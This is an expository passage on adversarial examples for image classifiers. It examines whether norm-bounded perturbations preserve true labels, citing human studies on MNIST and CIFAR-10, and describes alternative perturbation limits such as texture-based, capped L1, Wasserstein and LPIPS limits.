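Robust accuracy counts any label other than the original's as an error, so it requires every image in the allowed set to have the same correct label as the original. The perturbations can be visible. A ship with grain in the sky above it is still a ship, and a classifier that labels it a truck is wrong whether or not anyone notices the grain. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, identify the assumption that the correct label stays the same as the one behind the usual definition of an adversarial example.

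Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that these norms don't measure likeness well, because images that look alike can be far apart in a norm and images that are close can look different.

### Images that look alike but are far apart

Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is moved one pixel to the right, but wherever a dark pixel stood beside a light one, the value there changes by most of the valid range. If the image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift changes every value by 1 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is the largest infinity norm possible. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) use a similar shift to argue for a different measure of distance in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*.

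Sharif and colleagues measured the changes to two CIFAR-10 images that fool a network after a slight shift and rotation. The network classifies a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck, although both animals remain as easy to recognise as before. The infinity norm of each change is at least 0.87, almost 28 times the usual budget of 8/255. The 2-norm is at least 15.83, about 32 times the usual 0.5. SSIM also fails to capture the similarity, scoring only 0.36 for the two horse pictures. Attacks with a norm limit never produce such images and adversarial training never includes them, so robust accuracy under a norm is weak evidence of how a model handles them.

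An early dispute about the infinity norm concerned large changes to a few pixels. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their MNIST network by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, objected that this limit disadvantaged attacks designed for other norms. They dropped the limit and used an attack that minimises a mixture of the 1-norm and the squared 2-norm. They built their adversarial images on three undefended networks and tested them on the defended one.

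The changes to some of Sharma and Chen's images had an average infinity norm of 0.8 but a 2-norm of only 2.6. PGD changes with the same infinity norm had a 2-norm of 13.3, and the images looked far noisier. But the cleaner images fooled the network in only 39.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the PGD images. A stronger setting of Sharma and Chen's attack fooled it in 94.5% of cases, with a 2-norm of 4.2. They judged the images' appearance from example pictures, without a viewer study. Their result is now mainly of historical interest, since researchers routinely test models under several norms.

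### Images that are close but show something else

Sharif and colleagues also tested the opposite case, with 399 online participants in three studies. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images, and different people saw the original and attacked versions. In the two CIFAR-10 studies, the researchers made two attacked versions of each image with the same norm limit. They steered one towards a high SSIM score and the other towards a low one. The table gives the participants' average accuracy:

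| Limit | Unaltered images | Attacked, high SSIM | Attacked, low SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| 2-norm, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |

Under the same infinity-norm limit, people's accuracy differed by 43 percentage points depending on the pattern of the change. The limits tested were more than three times and twelve times the usual ones, and Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might not fool people.

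Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives a 2-norm of 5.5, so the infinity-norm images were no further from their originals in straight-line distance than the 2-norm images. People still misread the infinity-norm images more often, but the researchers built the two attacks differently and showed the resulting images to different participants, so the norm may not be the cause.

With a large enough budget, the assumption that the image stays the same fails for every image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 or more can turn any image uniformly grey. A model gives the grey image one label, so it can be robust on at most one class. The largest class in the MNIST test set, the ones, makes up 11.35% of the images, so robust accuracy on that set cannot exceed 11.35% at such a budget. Mądry and colleagues pointed to the grey image when they criticised a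 paper that reported 70% accuracy at an infinity-norm budget of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

Sharma and Chen's results fit this bound. They retrained Mądry and colleagues' network at different budgets, and it classified 91.14% of attacked images correctly at 0.3 but only 11.35% at 0.5, the score of a network that labels every image "1". It scored the same at 0.4, where an attack cannot turn the images uniformly grey, so at that budget the training had failed. Other researchers later trained networks successfully at 0.4.

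Tramèr and colleagues tested what people see at 0.3, the standard MNIST budget, and at 0.4. For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

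| Infinity-norm budget | Changed by the program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits changed label, and all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100. The search was not exhaustive, so the true share of digits that an attacker could turn into another digit is probably higher.

A model with perfect robust accuracy would get all these altered digits wrong. When people relabelled digits altered within a limit of 0.3, a network trained with PGD at that limit agreed with none of the new labels, while an undefended network agreed with 33%. The zero is expected, because adversarial training teaches a network to keep the original label throughout the allowed set.

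Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network whose developers had proved that it gives the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered within that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change has turned the image into a different digit.

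This creates a dilemma in choosing ε. For each image there is a smallest change that turns it into something else. A robust model may still fail on larger but harmless changes, such as a shift, if ε is below that size, and it has to get some images wrong if ε is above it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as classification. Under such a distance, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes, so a program could label any new image by finding the nearest labelled one. But a limit on attacks only has to keep other classes out of the allowed set, which doesn't require all pictures of dogs to be close together.

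### How high robust accuracy can go on CIFAR-10

The MNIST limit of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, so these results may not apply to photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They developed the network that leads the infinity-norm ranking with 73.71% robust accuracy, and collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack still fooled it. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals.

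People got about 64% of the attacked images they were shown right. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also recognise the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly, which gives a human accuracy of 90.46% over the whole test set.

They then counted how many images no longer clearly showed their labelled class, with the language model GPT-4 as a fourth rater. An image passed if two of the four raters named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 images that failed, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

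Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar ceiling by a separate calculation. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas for how robustness improves with scale. From these formulas, they predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Matching the human estimate would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark and that attacks should produce only images that still fit their labels.

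The 90% figure is rough. Only three people rated the images, all from the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points that people lost. The images came from attacks on a single network, and another network would yield a different set. The scaling prediction extends far beyond any training run, so its agreement with the human estimate may be partly luck.

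A network could also exceed human accuracy, scoring above 90%, by keeping the original label on pictures that now show something else, as the certified MNIST network did. That would be a fault, so gains above 90% would not be clear evidence of progress.

No defence has come close to this level since, and the same network still led the ranking in April 2026. However, the problem may become more common as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images that targeted robust networks fooled people more easily than images that targeted undefended ones, which worked only when people had little time to look.

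### The case for the simple limit

Mądry and colleagues wanted a precise definition of the attacks a model must resist. If the loss is low for every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A rule such as "no change that a person would notice" can't support this guarantee, because no program can check it. Mądry and colleagues chose the infinity norm as a natural starting point and left better measures of similarity to future research.

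According to *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026), a fixed norm also makes comparisons across attacks and models reproducible. Enforcing the limit takes one clip per pixel value, and anyone can check a finished image by subtracting the original.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared distances between MNIST digits and argued that some norms preserve labels better than others. In one pair, a 7 and a 9 differ by a 2-norm of 3.21 and an infinity norm of 0.996. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a 2-norm of 8.4. A 2-norm limit loose enough to allow that change would therefore also let an attacker replace the 7 with the 9, while an infinity-norm limit of 0.3 allows the change but not the replacement.

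In a similar example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a change with a 2-norm of 19. Random noise with the same 2-norm was imperceptible. Erasing an object usually requires large changes to individual values, which a small infinity-norm limit rules out. But their relabelled digits show that an attacker can sometimes fade one stroke and add another within the limit.

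The simple limit also works as a minimum test. A model that fails under a small perturbation has failed on an image that people still read correctly, even if it can resist other changes. This argument depends on the budget. It holds for about 93% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 by Bartoldson and colleagues' count, at least for attacks on their network. On MNIST at 0.3, it fails for at least a fifth of the digits in Tramèr and colleagues' sample. Tramèr and colleagues also found that even training at budgets below 0.1 made networks more likely than an undefended one to miss a real change of digit.

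Other measures are not clearly better at matching human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm? (2019)* found that none of pixel norms, SSIM, the Wasserstein distance or distances between a network's internal signals matched the point at which people just notice a difference. The 3-norm came closest but still varied a lot. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors, the result had a higher SSIM score against the original portrait (0.95) than the same portrait with random noise did (0.87).

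### Limits that follow the texture

PGD can use any limit in place of the norm if a program can find the nearest allowed image after each step. For example, the limit on each pixel can depend on the surrounding pixels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) allows larger changes in textured areas, where they are harder to see.

For a greyscale image, a program computes the standard deviation of each pixel value and its left and right neighbours, and then does the same vertically. It takes the square root of the smaller result, σᵢ, and allows a change of at most κσᵢ, where κ sets the overall strength. The new value must therefore lie between

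max(0, xᵢ − κσᵢ) and min(1, xᵢ + κσᵢ).

These numbers are fixed for a given image, so the projection still clips each pixel separately. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.04, σᵢ is 0.2, and κ = 0.8 allows a change of 0.16. In a plain sky, σᵢ is zero, so the pixels cannot change. σᵢ is also zero along a straight vertical edge, because values there differ from left to right but not from top to bottom.

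For colour images, Croce and Hein change the brightness of a pixel and roughly preserve its colour. Each of its three values x becomes (1 + λσ)x, with a single λ for the whole pixel. If y stands for the three values after the gradient step, the closest match is

λ = (sum of σx(y − x)) / (sum of σ²x²),

where both sums run over the three colours. The program then clips λ to its allowed interval. The three colour values now depend on one another, but each pixel is still independent of the rest.

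Croce and Hein also limit the number of changed pixels. After clipping, the program ranks the pixels by how much the squared distance would grow if each returned to its original value, and keeps only the changes to the highest-ranked pixels. With at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels changed, this attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 88.4% to 27.6%. The accuracy of a network trained on infinity-norm attacks fell from 79.9% to 50.4%. Croce and Hein call the changes imperceptible based on enlarged examples, so a viewer study would still be useful.

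### A total budget with a cap on each value

The infinity norm can also supplement another limit. A 1-norm budget restricts the total change but lets an attacker put much of it into a few conspicuous pixels. Shirian and colleagues add a cap c on the change to any single value. For a perturbation v after the gradient step, the projection has the form

δ′ᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), clipped to the interval from max(−c, −xᵢ) to min(c, 1 − xᵢ).

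As in the exact 2-norm projection, all values share one multiplier λ, which the program finds by bisection. If clipping alone meets the total budget, λ is zero.

In the earlier example with four pixel values and a 1-norm budget of 0.08, the exact projection without a cap was about (0.043, 0.02, −0.013, 0.003). With a cap of 0.03, it becomes (0.03, 0.02, −0.02, 0.01). The cap shrinks the first change by about 0.013, and the last two grow in magnitude by the same total. Clipping the uncapped projection would instead leave that 0.013 of the budget unused. With the cap, λ is zero for this budget, but a budget of 0.07 would need λ = 0.005.

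Shirian and colleagues ran three 1-norm attacks on six combinations of dataset and undefended network. In all 18 settings, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less on the change to each pixel, and in two settings a cap of 2/255 was enough. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest pixel change fell by 80%. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when it worked within the cap from the start, but on only 46.7% when the researchers clipped its finished perturbations.

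The capped images were also closer to the originals as measured by LPIPS, the network-based score. On an ImageNet network, the median LPIPS distance fell by 68.2% for Auto-PGD with a cap of 4/255, and by 38.1% for a minimum-norm attack with a cap of 8/255. Shirian and colleagues do not claim that people would find the changes harder to see.

Some of the uncapped attacks were weaker than they should have been. Against one ImageNet network, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. A cap only removes options, so a perfect attack would succeed at least as often without one. The share of success retained under a cap is therefore measured against an imperfect baseline.

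Results for adversarially trained networks were mixed. Against two networks trained on infinity-norm attacks, Auto-PGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested, up to 64/255. These networks already resist small changes to many pixels, so a 1-norm attack on them probably has to change a few pixels by a large amount.

### Counting how far brightness moves

The Wasserstein distance treats an image as a pile of brightness and measures the least work needed to rearrange it into another image, where work is the amount of brightness moved times the distance it travels. Wong and colleagues scale each image's total brightness to 1, so a limit of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel. Shifting a picture slightly produces a small Wasserstein distance, even though the infinity norm of the change can be close to 1. Turning a half-black, half-white picture slightly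 greyer has a small infinity norm but a large Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to cross the image.

The projection is much harder to compute than clipping. Even measuring the distance means choosing how much brightness to move from each pixel to every other, which gives more than a million unknowns for 1,024 pixels. Wong and colleagues add a term that makes the problem smoother, then solve it approximately with Sinkhorn iteration, which updates groups of variables in turn. They also let brightness move only to nearby pixels, so the computation grows in proportion to the image size.

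With a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. A network with certified protection against infinity-norm attacks fell only from 66% to 61%, so some of its robustness carried over to the new attack. A network trained on the new attack reached 76% accuracy under attack and 80.7% without it.

These figures probably overstate robustness, because the approximation leaves part of the budget unused. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks (2020)* measured the exact distance of the projected images and found that it was always much smaller than the budget, which made the attack substantially weaker.

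### Distances computed by a neural network

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) limits the LPIPS distance instead. The allowed set then depends on a network's internal signals and is irregular and nonconvex, so no formula gives the nearest allowed image. The paper's version of PGD approximates the projection with a technique based on Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces a curved function with a straight-line approximation.

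Choosing the step is also difficult. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the network's signals respond to each pixel value, and g the gradient of the attacker's loss. The best small step is proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

If the signals were just the pixel values, this would be the ordinary 2-norm step. JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries for a 224 × 224 colour image, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step too. Their stronger attack penalises LPIPS distances above the budget instead of projecting during the search.

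Training on such attacks protected against a wider range of changes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks against five attacks: infinity-norm, 2-norm, spatial distortion, recolouring and changes to JPEG data. Their network, which had not been trained on any of the five, classified 32.5% of images correctly under all of them. The figure was 12.3% for a network trained on 2-norm attacks and 0.5% for one trained on infinity-norm attacks.

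In an online study by Laidlaw and colleagues, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across seven kinds of attack. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker can search for images on which they disagree. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics (2023)* found that imperceptible changes can often reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third, without changing people's opinion. Laidlaw and colleagues can compute LPIPS with a different network from the one under attack, but the attacker still needs gradients through both networks and can use them to search for large visible changes that LPIPS scores as small.
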